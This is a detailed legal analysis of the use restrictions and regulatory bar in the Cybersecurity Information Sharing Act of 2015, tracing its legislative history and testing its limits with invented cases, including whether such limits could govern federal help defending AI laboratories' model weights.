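# Use restrictions in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, and whether they could govern federal help in defending AI laboratories

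## What the law does and how it came about

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the Act) is a United States federal law that protects companies from lawsuits when they voluntarily share information about cyberattacks with the federal government or one another. The government may use what it receives only for purposes that the Act lists. A rule that restricts information given for one purpose to a set list of uses is called a use limit. The Act appears in sections 1501 to 1510 of Title 6 of the U.S. Code. Congress set it to expire after ten years and has let it lapse twice. The current extension, part of a stopgap spending bill that the House approved in September, runs to December 11, 2026, according to Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to last through 2035,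 as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*.

### The bargain

A company under attack often knows things that no government agency knows, such as which internet address the intruder came from, what the malicious file looked like, and which weakness let the intruder in. If the company tells others in time, they can block the same intruder. Before 2015, experts broadly agreed that companies shared too little of this information. One likely reason was fear of liability. In a survey of more than 700 information-security practitioners, half named it as the main reason for staying out of schemes to exchange threat data, according to *Cybersecurity and Information Sharing*, a legal analysis that the Congressional Research Service, Congress's research arm, published in March 2015.

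Companies feared that passing records of their network traffic to a competitor might break a privacy law or invite an antitrust claim. If they gave the same records to the government, someone could obtain them through a public-records request and the attack would become news. A company might also lose intellectual property rights in what it disclosed, a regulator might use the company's account of its own weaknesses against it, and customers' details might end up in government files. Nobody could say with confidence how general privacy and antitrust laws applied to sharing, so a cautious company lawyer had good reason to advise against it, although the Congressional Research Service did not conclude that it was plainly illegal.

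Firms also complained that they got little information in return. In a later report with the same main title (November 2015), the Congressional Research Service noted the complaint that federal agencies shared their own information poorly, especially classified information. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence agreed in its report *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2015) and blamed overclassification and parochialism.

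The Act gives firms immunity from certain suits, confidentiality for what they share, and a rule against regulators using that information against them. In exchange, the government gets information about attacks on private networks, which it may use only for the listed purposes. In June 2015, one of the Senate bill's sponsors said on the floor that a company with liability protection would "feel free" to share (Congressional Record, 2015). The Congressional Research Service was less sure. It cautioned that legal protection might not reduce companies' resistance to sharing by much, and that traditional security practice favors secrecy.

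### What companies may share, and with whom

The scope of the Act's protections and limits depends on a few definitions. These were in the Act itself until December 2022, when Congress moved most of them to section 650 of Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code, among the laws that govern the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA is the part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that runs the federal sharing system.

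Other definitions in the Act build on the term "cybersecurity threat", which means any action that involves an information system and may lead to an unauthorized effort to harm the system or the information on it. The harm may be to security, availability, confidentiality or integrity. The definition excludes activity that the First Amendment protects and conduct that involves only a breach of a consumer terms-of-service or licensing agreement. A "security vulnerability" is any attribute of hardware, software, process or procedure that could help someone defeat a security control.

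A cyber threat indicator is information necessary to describe or identify a threat or vulnerability of this kind. The statute lists what the information may concern:

- malicious reconnaissance, meaning the probing or watching of a system to find its weaknesses
- a method of defeating a security control or exploiting a vulnerability
- a vulnerability itself, including odd activity that seems to reveal one
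- a method of tricking a legitimate user into letting an attacker in
- the means by which an attacker controls a system remotely
- the actual or potential harm from an incident, including a description of what the attacker took
- any other attribute of a threat, unless some other law forbids its disclosure

Suppose a company's web server logs show that one address has been sending traffic that appears to test whether the company's content management system lacks a recent security patch. This is the first example in the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024). The company may share the address and the pattern of the probing because they describe malicious reconnaissance. The same logs will probably also hold records of ordinary visitors, which the word "necessary" excludes because nobody needs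 them to describe the probing.

An indicator can still reveal a good deal about the victim. In another example from the guidance, an engineering company describes the types of files an intruder seems to have copied, to warn firms with similar assets. The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice also accept that an account of how a system ran before the attack may count as an indicator if the method of attack makes no sense without it.

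The other kind of information the Act covers is a defensive measure, which is a technique, tool or other step applied to an information system to detect, prevent or mitigate a known or suspected threat or vulnerability. It can be as simple as a device that restricts access to a network. The definition excludes anything that destroys, substantially harms or gives unauthorized access to somebody else's system without consent, which rules out breaking into the attacker's computers in return.

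All of this sharing must be for a cybersecurity purpose, which the Act defines as protecting an information system, or the information on it, from a threat or vulnerability. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence called this definition one of the main limits on what companies and agencies may do with the data. The government may also use the data for other purposes listed in the Act.

Section 1501 of the U.S. Code names seven "appropriate federal entities" that receive the data. They are the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and six departments: Homeland Security, Justice, Defense, Commerce, Energy and the Treasury. A company normally sends its indicators to DHS, whose system passes them on to the other six, so the company cannot share only with an agency it trusts. Much of the opposition in Congress to this sharing arose because the seven include the Justice Department,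 which prosecutes crimes, and the Defense Department, which houses the National Security Agency (NSA).

### From CISPA to the spending law of 2015

The House passed the first major bill, the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act (CISPA), in April 2012 by 248 votes to 168. It would have opened a channel between companies and the intelligence agencies. The White House threatened a veto, objecting that the bill did too little to protect confidentiality and civil liberties, and the Senate never took it up. A Senate bill with its own sharing provisions failed the same year. The House passed CISPA again in April 2013, by 288 to 127, and again the Senate did not act.

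Less than two months later Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists documents showing that the agency was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk and obtaining data from large internet companies. Many people now saw a bill to send more company data toward the intelligence agencies as an extension of that surveillance. The Senate Intelligence Committee approved its own bill by 12 votes to 3 in July 2014, but the full Senate did not vote on it.

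A run of large breaches probably revived the effort. Thieves took contact details for up to 70 million people from the retailer Target, and later for about 76 million households from the bank J.P. Morgan Chase. In late 2014 an attack on Sony Pictures disrupted the company's systems and exposed the personal details of thousands of employees. By the spring of 2015 both chambers of Congress were advancing bills.

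The House passed two bills and then combined them. The Protecting Cyber Networks Act, from the Intelligence Committee, gave the larger role to the intelligence agencies and passed 307 to 116 on April 22. A Homeland Security Committee bill gave the larger role to DHS and passed 355 to 63 on April 23. The choice of agency mattered a good deal after Snowden's disclosures. On the floor, members amended each bill to expire after seven years, voting 313 to 110 for the change to the Protecting Cyber Networks Act, but the enacted law has a ten-year term.

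The Senate's bill was S. 754, sponsored by Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein, the chairman and vice chairman of the Intelligence Committee. The committee approved it by 14 votes to 1. Ron Wyden, who cast the vote against it, wrote in the committee's report that an information-sharing bill without adequate privacy protection is "a surveillance bill by another name". Two of his objections concern the design of the use limit. First, a company had to remove personal information only if it knew, when it shared, that the information was personal and unrelated to a threat, which gave it little reason to look closely. Second, he saw a double standard in letting the government use an individual's data to prosecute that individual while generally barring it from using a company's data to regulate that company. For companies, the protection from regulatory use was the reason to take part, since a company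 will not share a warning that it expects regulators to use against it.

Susan Collins, by contrast, doubted that voluntary sharing would protect the most important infrastructure, and proposed requiring a small number of operators to report successful intrusions. DHS had by then identified 63 entities where a single cyber incident could reasonably cause damage on the scale of $50 billion. The committee rejected her amendment 8 to 7, and the scheme stayed wholly voluntary.

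S. 754 then stalled. An attempt in June to attach it to the annual defense bill failed, and in July DHS, the department that would run the system, raised concerns. The Senate passed a revised text on October 27 by 74 to 21. Negotiators settled the differences with the House, and Congress put the result into the year-end spending law, which President Barack Obama signed on December 18, 2015. The final text differs in places from the bill the committee described in April, including in its list of permitted uses.

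### The parts of the Act

Section 1502, which follows the definitions, directs federal officials to set up procedures for sharing threat information with companies, including classified information for people with security clearances. Section 1503 allows companies to do three things for a cybersecurity purpose: monitor their own systems, and other people's with written consent; operate defensive measures on the same terms; and share indicators and defensive measures with each other and with the government. Section 1503 also contains the antitrust exemption.

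Section 1504 governs what happens once data reaches the government. It creates the DHS portal, whose automated channel is the Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) system, and calls for guidelines on privacy and civil liberties. It exempts shared data from public-records laws and preserves trade-secret protection. It also contains the use limit and, with a narrow exception, bars government bodies from using shared data to regulate the lawful activities of a company or other non-federal entity.

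Section 1505 requires courts to dismiss suits over monitoring or sharing that complied with the Act. For sharing with the federal government, this protection generally depends on using the DHS process (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Federal Guidance on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, 2016). There is an exception for a regulated company that talks to its own regulator about a threat. Section 1506 covers oversight and relies heavily on inspectors general, who audit federal agencies from within and report to agency heads and Congress. Section 1510 sets the expiry date.

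Section 1507 lists many things the Act does not do, some of which concern government pressure on companies. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, nothing in the bill allowed agencies to demand information from a company, or to withhold their own warnings or a federal contract until the company provided some.

### Why AI laboratories come into it

The Act does not specifically address artificial intelligence, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes. In November 2026, infrastructure operators wrote to Congress that AI threats made renewal urgent, as Geller (2026) reported in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*. They were worried about attackers who use AI, but the law may also matter for defending AI laboratories. A laboratory's most valuable possession may be its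 model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because whoever copies them can run the model. Foreign intelligence services have an obvious motive to steal them, and a private company may not be able to keep such a service out alone. It may need warnings drawn from classified intelligence, or government specialists on its network during an intrusion. But officials who provide this help learn how the laboratory's systems work and where they are weak, and they may acquire access that outlasts the emergency. They could use that knowledge and access to regulate the laboratory, press it for favors, or gain some control over the models themselves. A laboratory that foresees this may refuse the help, much as firms before 2015 kept their attack data to themselves. Congress addressed the firms' reluctance by letting the government have the data but restricting what it could do with it.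 Whether the same approach could work for a laboratory depends first on how tightly the Act restricts the government's use of what it receives.

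## What the government may and may not do with shared data

The use limit is one paragraph of section 1504 of the U.S. Code. Subparagraph (A) lists the permitted uses, and (B) forbids all others. Subparagraph (C) requires agencies to follow the Act's privacy guidelines and protect personal information, and (D) contains the rule against regulatory use (the "regulatory bar"). The list in (A) applies to disclosure and retention as well as use, so an agency needs a permitted purpose even to keep an indicator or pass it to another agency.

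### The permitted uses

Clause (i) allows any use for a cybersecurity purpose, the same protective purpose for which companies share data. Officials may use the data to protect systems that don't belong to the company that shared it. If a bank reports the address an intruder came from, for example, DHS can block that address on federal networks and warn other banks. *A Deep Dive on the Final CISA Guidelines* (2016), by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, describes the Act's definition of this purpose as quite broad and reads it as covering physical threats to a computer system.

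Clause (ii) allows officials to use the data to identify a cybersecurity threat, including its source, or a security vulnerability. Much of this would count as a cybersecurity purpose anyway. The clause probably matters most for attribution, or finding out who is behind an attack, because naming an attacker does not by itself protect anybody's computer. An intelligence analyst can add a shared address to a file on a foreign hacking unit without showing that the file will help block the next intrusion. It is less clear what officials may do once they have a name. They may use the data to prosecute the hacker under clause (v), but they may use it to impose economic sanctions on the hacker's government only if sanctions count as a way of protecting computer systems.

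Clause (iii) lets officials use shared data to respond to, prevent or mitigate a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm. Such threats include terrorist attacks and the use of weapons of mass destruction. The threat need not involve computers. For example, if a company shares messages from a server that intruders had taken over, and one message describes a plan to bomb a railway station, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) may act on it. The Act does not define "serious economic harm", set a minimum dollar amount for it, or require that the threatened harm be a crime.

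Clause (iv) covers serious threats to a minor, including sexual exploitation and threats to physical safety. Under this clause, officials may investigate and prosecute threats as well as respond to and prevent them. The threat must be serious but need not be specific, and the clause does not list offenses, so any crime that seriously endangers a child seems to qualify.

Clause (v) is the crime list, and most of the argument over the Act has been about it. Officials may use shared data to prevent, investigate, disrupt or prosecute two groups of offenses. One group consists of any offense that arises out of a threat described in clause (iii), so the FBI may use the railway message to convict the bombers as well as to stop them. The other consists of offenses in three parts of the federal criminal code:

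- sections 1028 to 1030, which cover false identity documents, identity theft, fraud with payment cards and passwords, and computer intrusion
- chapter 37, on espionage and censorship, which includes the Espionage Act
- chapter 90, on the theft of trade secrets, including theft for the benefit of a foreign government

The Act describes sections 1028 to 1030 as relating to fraud and identity theft, but the most important of them, section 1030, is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Chapter 90 would probably cover a foreign spy who copied an AI laboratory's model weights, provided the laboratory had kept them secret. But most of the listed offenses do not require a computer. Somebody who forges a driver's license with a printer and a laminating machine may violate section 1028, and an engineer who steals paper drawings from a factory may violate chapter 90.

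### What "solely" adds

Subparagraph (A) permits use "solely for" these purposes, which makes the list complete. Without the word "solely", a government lawyer could argue that the list merely confirmed some uses and left the rest to an agency's existing authority. Subparagraph (B) reinforces this limit by barring federal agencies and departments from receiving, keeping or using shared data for any purpose that (A) does not permit. Under section 1507 of the U.S. Code, nothing in the Act creates or changes any authority to use the data for other purposes.

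The government may therefore use an indicator only for a purpose the statute lists, however useful or harmless another use might be. A public-health agency could not use shared data to study which hospitals run old software unless the study would help protect them. Even a listed use must be consistent with other federal law. For example, agents must still get a warrant if their next step requires one.

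"Solely" probably also rules out some mixed motives. The 2011 version of CISPA, the earlier House bill, allowed any lawful, non-regulatory use as long as one significant purpose was cybersecurity or protecting national security. An agent tracing malware could therefore have searched the same data for signs of tax evasion. Under the present wording, the tax search would need a listed purpose of its own, and it has none. The answer is less clear if the agent notices the tax evasion by chance while tracing malware for a proper reason. Noticing it is not an improper use of the data, but sending the data to the tax authorities would be.

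### Three invented cases

Suppose malicious software spreads through an architecture firm's office chat system. The firm sends DHS the malicious messages and accidentally includes a day of the surrounding conversation, in which an employee arranges to sell cocaine. DHS passes the whole file to the Justice Department, which includes the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). May DEA agents open a case?

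On the ordinary facts, the agents may not use the chat, because drug dealing is not among the listed crimes and a routine sale does not arise out of a specific threat of death or serious harm. They may not cite the chat in a search warrant application or keep it in case it becomes useful. If the buyer is fifteen, however, clause (iv) probably applies. If the seller writes that the batch has already killed someone and that he will deliver the rest on Friday, agents could reasonably treat that as a specific threat of death.

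The better reading is that the use limit in (B) also covers unrelated material shared as part of an indicator, though the wording leaves room for dispute. (B) protects cyber threat indicators and defensive measures, and an indicator is information *necessary* to describe a threat. A prosecutor might therefore argue that a conversation about cocaine, which is not necessary to describe malware, was never an indicator and that (B) does not cover it. But the Act refers several times to indicators "containing" personal information, which makes sense only if an indicator can include some extra material. The prosecutor's reading would also give the least protection to the data that the firm should not have sent.

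In practice, misuse of the data is harder to detect than the law is to interpret. An agent who has read the chat might watch the employee, see a sale and build the case on that, a practice known as parallel construction. The court file would then contain no trace of the shared data. According to emptywheel, a blog on national-security law, Senator Jon Tester proposed that the government report how often it used the data to investigate people as well as to prosecute them, which would have forced the FBI to track where its leads came from. The enacted law requires a count of prosecutions only.

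In the second case, a defense contractor notices that someone has copied classified files from a restricted folder late at night and sent them to an outside account, which belongs to a newspaper reporter. The contractor shares the account name and the method with DHS.

The government may use this data to find and prosecute the leaker. The Espionage Act makes it a crime to pass national-defense information to a person who has no right to receive it, and prosecutors have used it against both spies and officials who gave documents to the press. The 2015 Act's list of permitted uses includes all of chapter 37, with no exception for leaks to journalists. If the leaker opened a folder that was off limits, the computer-crime provision may also apply.

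The reporter's position is less certain. The First Amendment exclusion in the definition of a cybersecurity threat affects what the contractor may share. But the crime list has no such exclusion, so the Act would not stop agents from using the data to investigate the reporter for receiving or publishing the files. Any protection would have to come from the Constitution or from other rules on investigating the press. If the document is embarrassing but has nothing to do with national defense, such as an unfavorable budget memo, an agency that only wants to know who gave it to the reporter has no listed purpose for using the data, unless the source broke into a computer to get it.

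CDT also pointed out that an agency may keep personal information in an indicator, even after discovering that it has no connection with any cyber threat, if the information is directly relevant to an Espionage Act or computer-crime investigation. The agency must destroy such information only once it knows that the information is not directly related to any authorized use, and those uses include catching leakers.

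The last case is closest to what an AI laboratory would worry about. A hospital's security team finds an unknown flaw in a widely used remote-access program and reports it to DHS. The flaw is a security vulnerability, so the report counts as an indicator and goes automatically to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The software's maker does not know about the flaw yet. The NSA would like to use it to read a foreign trade ministry's mail.

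The list does not allow that, because breaking into a ministry to learn its negotiating position does not protect an information system from a threat. Clause (ii) does not allow it either, since it lets officials identify a vulnerability but does not mention exploiting one. The NSA would also violate the limit if it held the report back solely to keep the flaw open, because (B) covers retention.

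Other targets would be easier to justify. If the NSA used the flaw to enter the phone of a man planning a particular bombing, it would be preventing a specific threat of death. If the FBI used it to shut down a server that criminals were using to steal passwords, it would be disrupting a listed crime. Both agencies would still need legal authority for the intrusion, because the list doesn't provide it.

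Spying on foreign hackers falls somewhere between these examples. Suppose the NSA uses the flaw to enter the network of a foreign military unit that attacks American companies, to learn what the unit will attack next. This looks like identifying a threat and its source, and it may well protect American systems, but it is also an ordinary intelligence operation against hackers. The text seems to permit it, and an agency that described its aims broadly enough could probably justify much other foreign intelligence work in the same way. A separate clause preserving authorized intelligence activities makes the boundary even harder to determine. The list also doesn't require the NSA to tell the software's maker about the flaw.

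### What Congress bargained over

The wording of the list of permitted uses changed several times in 2015, and the changes reflect the interests that were trying to shape it. The broadest use in the earlier House bill, CISPA, was national security. As passed by the House in 2012, CISPA allowed the government to use shared data "to protect the national security of the United States", without requiring a particular threat or crime. Under that wording, the NSA could have used shared data to help it read a foreign trade ministry's mail. The Act does not list national security as a permitted use, which is probably the most important difference between the two.

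The table compares the bill that the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence described in April 2015 with the law that Congress enacted in December.

| Subject | Committee bill, April 2015 | Enacted law, December 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Threats of death or serious harm | Must be "imminent" | Must be "specific" |
| Use of an information system by a foreign adversary or terrorist | A separate permitted purpose | No separate entry |
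| Serious violent felonies | On the crime list | Not on the list |
| Serious threats to minors | Respond, prevent, mitigate | Also investigate and prosecute |
| Use by state and local police | Only with the consent of the company that shared | No consent needed |
| Regulatory bar | Data may not be "directly used" | Data may not be "used" |

Privacy advocates won the removal of violent felonies from the permitted uses of shared data. The committee's bill would have let police use the data to solve a robbery or a carjacking that had no connection with computers. The sponsors, Burr and Feinstein, removed this provision in their managers' amendment, the revised text they brought to the Senate floor in October. Companies had little reason to defend it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2015), in a paper for an industry coalition, called the sponsors' revisions prudent.

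"Imminent" lasted longer. It was still in the bill when the Senate voted on October 27, according to *Senate Passes Cybersecurity Legislation in 74-21 Vote*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, so the change to "specific" came in the final negotiations with the House. A threat can be specific without being imminent, such as a plot to poison a named city's water supply next summer, or imminent without being very specific, such as a warning that somebody will attack something this weekend. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence had stressed that "imminent" applied to every threat in the clause, including terrorism. The change probably helped the police more than it restricted them, because most investigations take months and they no longer have to wait until a plot is about to be carried out.

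The consent rule for state and local police also disappeared. LegiScan's *US SB754*, a summary of the Senate bill on a legislation-tracking site, notes that these agencies could use indicators against crime only if the company that shared them agreed. Under section 1503 of the U.S. Code, a state, tribal or local government may now use the data for any purpose on the federal list without the company's consent. This provision is also looser than its federal counterpart, because it allows use "for the purposes described" in the federal list but lacks the word "solely" and has no equivalent of subparagraph (B). A court would probably treat the list as complete for states too, though it would have to infer this.

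### The regulatory bar

Companies were most concerned about how regulators would use shared data. Subparagraph (D) bars federal, state, tribal and local governments from using it to regulate the lawful activities of a non-federal entity, expressly including through enforcement actions. The bar also covers anything a company does "pursuant to mandatory standards". Protected activities include monitoring a network, running defensive measures and sharing indicators.

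Suppose a gas pipeline company reports an intrusion to DHS. The report shows that the attacker got in with one stolen password because the company's remote-access system had no second check. No rule required one. The agency that regulates pipelines reads the report and wants to fine the company under a general duty to operate safely, or to order it to add a second check. The bar blocks both, because the company's conduct was lawful and the agency learned of it from data the company shared under the Act.

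Suppose the same report shows the company's own engineers breaking into a competitor's network to copy its designs. The bar does not block a prosecution, because the break-in was not a lawful activity. Computer intrusion and trade-secret theft are on the crime list, so federal prosecutors may use the report against the company that sent it.

Many violations lie between these two examples. If the report revealed that the company was dumping waste illegally, the regulatory bar would not apply, since dumping is not lawful. But a federal environmental agency would still need a permitted purpose under (A), and pollution is not on the list unless it amounts to a specific threat of serious harm. For federal agencies, then, the default prohibition in (B) blocks many of the uses that a reader might expect the regulatory bar to block. The bar adds a restriction where a regulator could claim a cybersecurity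 purpose. For example, an agency that fines companies for weak passwords can reasonably say that it is protecting information systems, which clause (i) would otherwise allow.

The text that the U.S. Senate passed in October was weaker in two ways. First, it said only that governments could not "directly" use the data to regulate. A regulator could have read the pipeline company's report, demanded the company's own records the next day, and brought a case on those records alone, arguing that it had used the report only indirectly. The final Act omits "directly" and so seems to prevent this, although the company would have trouble proving what prompted the demand. Second, the Senate text did not mention mandatory standards. The Act's reference to them helps industries, such as electricity, that already have binding security rules. It plainly covers steps that a utility takes to comply with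 a rule, but it is debatable whether it covers a failed attempt to comply, which a regulator would call a violation.

The one substantive exception allows an agency with regulatory authority "specifically relating to" the prevention or mitigation of cyber threats to use shared data to inform the development or implementation of regulations for information systems. If a dozen pipeline companies report break-ins through the same kind of password system, a regulator with power over pipeline cybersecurity may write a rule requiring the whole industry to add a second login check. An agency with only a general power over unfair business practices probably cannot rely on the exception, because that power does not relate specifically to cyber threats. A second, technical exception keeps the bar from interfering with the Act's own procedures.

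The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence called the exception narrow and said it was meant to improve the government's understanding of cyber threats. "Development" fits that description reasonably well, but "implementation" is harder to limit. It might mean explaining a rule to industry or deciding which companies to inspect first. The word "inform" suggests background knowledge rather than evidence in a case, and reading "implementation" to include enforcement would undo much of the bar. Still, a company that shares data may help produce a rule that then binds it, and the regulator can enforce that rule with evidence from its own inspections. An AI laboratory that reported an intrusion would face the same prospect if an agency could set security rules for laboratories.

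Section 1503 of the U.S. Code repeats the bar and the exception for data that companies share with a state, tribal or local government. Subparagraph (D) covers only data that reached the federal government, so without section 1503, a warning that a company sent directly to its state police could have ended up with the state's utility commission. The repetition matters more than it seems for states, because no express default prohibition applies to them. A state agency that found evidence of illegal dumping in shared data could argue that neither the bar nor any other express rule in the Act stopped it from acting.

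### The dispute over police use

Ron Wyden still objected after the sponsors removed violent felonies from the permitted uses of shared data. He told the Senate on October 22 that Americans would look at the revised text and see "yet another surveillance bill", according to the Congressional Record.

His argument depends on how several provisions work together. Companies share data for a cybersecurity purpose, but the government may then use it for any purpose on the list. He thought the duty to remove known personal information required almost no search for it. The definition of a threat covers anything that "may" result in harm to a network, which he thought would encourage companies to share data about events that were probably innocent. Police would thus receive personal records that nobody needed for security, and could search them for evidence of fraud, leaks or hacking without asking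 a judge and without the people concerned knowing. The Act also sets aside privacy laws that would otherwise stop a company from handing over its customers' communications.

CDT made a similar case in 2016, after the government had issued final privacy guidelines that repeated the list of permitted uses without narrowing it. The group objected to the undefined phrase "serious economic harm" and to the inclusion of the Espionage Act and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, both of which it said had been abused. It also objected to the verbs "preventing" and "disrupting". An agency investigating a crime has some sign that one has occurred, but an agency trying to prevent crime can justify keeping data that shows nothing wrong today because it may be useful later. CDT feared that agencies would put indicators into a database and mine it for years.

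Burr and Feinstein replied that their amendment had met the objection. According to the Congressional Record, Burr told the Senate on October 20 that it eliminated the government's uses of the data for "noncyber crimes". Feinstein went further the next day, saying in the Record that the provision on violent felonies had allowed privacy groups to call the measure a surveillance bill, that the provision was gone, and that the bill now prohibited using shared information for crimes unrelated to cybersecurity. The amendment had also limited companies to sharing for cybersecurity purposes. Both sponsors stressed that nobody had to take part.

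Thomas Carper, the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee, answered Wyden. He said in the Congressional Record that a company had to remove personal information before sharing data, and that DHS would then check the data again before passing it on. A *Washington Post* editorial, which Feinstein put into the Congressional Record, took the sponsors' side and called the surveillance charge alarmist. Richard Durbin, another Democrat, told the Senate on the final day that the limit on sharing was a valuable step toward keeping the bill from becoming a tool of surveillance. But he also wanted a narrower definition of a threat and a stronger duty to remove personal information, and neither change became law. He named Apple, Google and Microsoft among the large companies that could not support the bill as it stood.

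The critics were right about the wording of the list. Feinstein said the bill excluded crimes unrelated to cybersecurity, but the text covers forged identity cards, stolen paper drawings, plots to kill and crimes against children. On the day Burr introduced the amendment, emptywheel's *CISA Moves* pointed out that the supposed list of cyber crimes still extended to threats to property. The sponsors had a better point about the word "surveillance". The Act gives no agency the power to tap a line or demand a record, and the government gets only what companies choose to send. But the companies' customers and employees bear the risk of prosecution and do not make that choice, so the voluntary design does not answer Wyden's complaint on their behalf. The harm the crime list can do depends mainly on how much personal information reaches the government. If companies send only addresses and samples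 of malware, police will find little in them about ordinary people.

Wyden's charge of a double standard between companies and individuals is only partly fair. The regulatory bar covers only lawful conduct, and a company that commits a listed crime has no more protection than a person who does. The default prohibition protects an individual whose offense is not on the list, such as the cocaine seller at the architecture firm, just as it protects the company that dumps waste. But the company, unlike the individual, decides what to send and can leave out whatever might embarrass it.

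Individuals also have no remedy under the Act if an agency breaks the rules. Both House bills of 2015 would have let people sue the federal government for intentional or willful violations, with minimum damages of $1,000 and attorney fees, according to the Congressional Research Service's comparison of the bills. One bill covered breaches of the use restrictions, and the other covered breaches of the privacy guidelines. The Senate bill had no such provision, although Wyden asked for one, and the final law followed the Senate bill. The law requires agencies to have sanctions for employees who knowingly and willfully misuse the data, and otherwise leaves it to inspectors general to judge whether the government's uses were appropriate.

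## Information and activities the limits do not reach

The use limit and the regulatory bar in section 1504 of the U.S. Code apply only to indicators and defensive measures "provided to the Federal Government under this subchapter", meaning under the Act. Whether they apply therefore depends on how the government got the information. If the FBI learns the same facts from a search warrant, a subpoena, an informant, a government contract or a report that another law requires, the Act does not restrict its use of the information from that source.

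### When sharing falls under the Act

The Departments of Homeland Security and Justice say that the Act does not protect sharing that breaks its rules on content, purpose or the removal of personal information, but that such sharing is not unlawful in itself.

The definition of an indicator excludes more than a company might expect. The departments give the example of a hacked personal computer. Most of the data on its hard drive does not describe a threat, so sharing the whole drive may fall outside the Act, although the Act would cover indicators the company extracted from it. The departments apply the same reasoning to bulk network logs. A few irrelevant messages attached to a malware sample, however, are probably still part of an indicator. Investigators may well want the whole drive in the first days after a break-in, when nobody knows which files matter.

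The duty to remove personal information could, when a company breaches it, leave the people it is meant to protect worse off. According to the departments, a company that leaves in details it knows to be personal and irrelevant loses its immunity and the Act's other protections. If the data also stops counting as shared "under" the Act, the limit on its use no longer applies. A court would have some reason to reject that result, because section 1506 of the U.S. Code requires inspectors general to assess the data shared under the Act, including personal information that companies shared in violation of it. Congress therefore seems to have regarded improperly shared data as still within the Act.

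A similar problem arises when data passes through a middleman. Many companies share with an Information Sharing and Analysis Center, an industry group that pools threat data and may pass it on to the government. The departments treat each transmission as a separate act of sharing. If the center breaks the rules when it forwards a company's data to DHS, the center loses its immunity but the company keeps its own. An agency could then argue that the use limit does not cover the government's copy because it came from the center's faulty transmission, even though the company followed the rules.

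The Act does not cover data from foreign governments, because its definition of a non-federal entity excludes foreign powers. For example, if an American bank sends DHS the address of a server used to attack the bank, the use limit applies to that copy of the address, but not to a copy that an allied intelligence service sends to the NSA.

### What section 1507 preserves

Section 1507 of the U.S. Code consists mostly of savings clauses, which preserve existing powers, duties and arrangements that a new law might otherwise seem to change.

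Subsection (a) preserves other lawful disclosures, including reports of crime, and the government's lawful use of them, "even when such otherwise lawful disclosures duplicate or replicate disclosures made under this subchapter". This is the Act's clearest statement that an agency may hold both a restricted and an unrestricted copy of the same facts. The drafting is untidy, because the first half of the subsection also describes the preserved disclosures as made "under this subchapter". Read alone, that phrase might suggest that agencies could put even a portal report to any lawful use. But the second half contrasts the preserved disclosures with those made under the Act, so the two must be different.

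Subsection (d) leaves in place any duty under another law to give the government information. Suppose a pipeline company must report serious intrusions to its regulator. The Departments of Homeland Security and Justice say that sending indicators through AIS will not normally satisfy that duty, because AIS accepts only a standard set of fields and regulators want more detail. The company therefore makes two reports. The regulatory bar covers only the one sent through AIS, so the regulator may use the mandatory report to fine the company. If the company also sends the regulator a voluntary warning about the attack, that message can qualify as sharing under the Act and so may be subject to different rules from the mandatory report.

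Under subsection (f), the Act does not change existing sharing relationships, prevent new ones or require anyone to use the DHS process. A company that traded threat data with an agency before 2015 could continue doing so. The departments advise that a company sharing with CISA need not use any special wording to claim the Act's protections. As a result, it can be unclear whether a message to a long-standing government contact was shared under the Act or under the older arrangement.

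Subsection (g) preserves contracts, including those between companies and agencies. Subsection (c) mainly protects secrecy. A company that mishandles a classified warning gets no immunity from federal enforcement, and agencies keep their authority to protect classified information, intelligence sources and national security. But subsection (c) also contains a much broader clause that could weaken the use limit.

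### Paragraph (c)(2) against subsection (j)

Paragraph (c)(2) bars reading anything in the Act "to affect the conduct of authorized law enforcement or intelligence activities". Under subsection (j), the Act does not authorize agencies to keep or use shared data for any purpose it does not permit. These provisions could conflict if an FBI agent found evidence of bribery in data that a company sent to DHS. Investigating bribery is not on the list of permitted uses, so the suspect could object under (j), but the agent could cite (c)(2) to justify pursuing the evidence.

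On the narrow reading, (c)(2) protects investigations and intelligence operations that rely on other information. The FBI need not drop a wiretap because a company has reported the same hacker to DHS, but the company's report remains subject to the list. The list of crimes supports this reading. Every FBI bribery or drug case is an authorized law-enforcement activity, so if (c)(2) opened shared data to all such activities, the list would have no effect, and privacy advocates would have gained nothing when the sponsors struck violent felonies from it. Congress would also have had no need to preserve the use of duplicates in subsection (a), since agents could use the original. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, describing a bill that already contained both clauses, wrote that the government could use sensitive information only for "limited cybersecurity and public safety purposes".

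The broad reading relies on the word "nothing", which on its face includes the use limit. Telling an agent to ignore evidence already on her screen plainly affects the conduct of an investigation. Subsection (j) also gives the suspect only limited help, because under it the Act does not authorize other uses but also does not "modify any existing authority" to make them. A government lawyer could argue that the FBI already had authority to investigate bribery with any information it lawfully held, and that (j) did not change that authority. The suspect's lawyer would reply that "modify" here means "enlarge", and that subparagraph (B) of the use limit expressly forbids the use regardless of what authority the FBI had before.

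The narrow reading is stronger for ordinary crime, because the broad reading leaves so little of the use limit in effect. Courts generally try to give every provision some effect, and they tend to let a specific rule prevail over a general one. The answer is less certain for intelligence work, since an agency that spies on foreign hackers can already claim to be identifying a threat. A court that accepted the narrow reading might still rely on (c)(2) to decide a close case for the agency, which may be all the agency needs.

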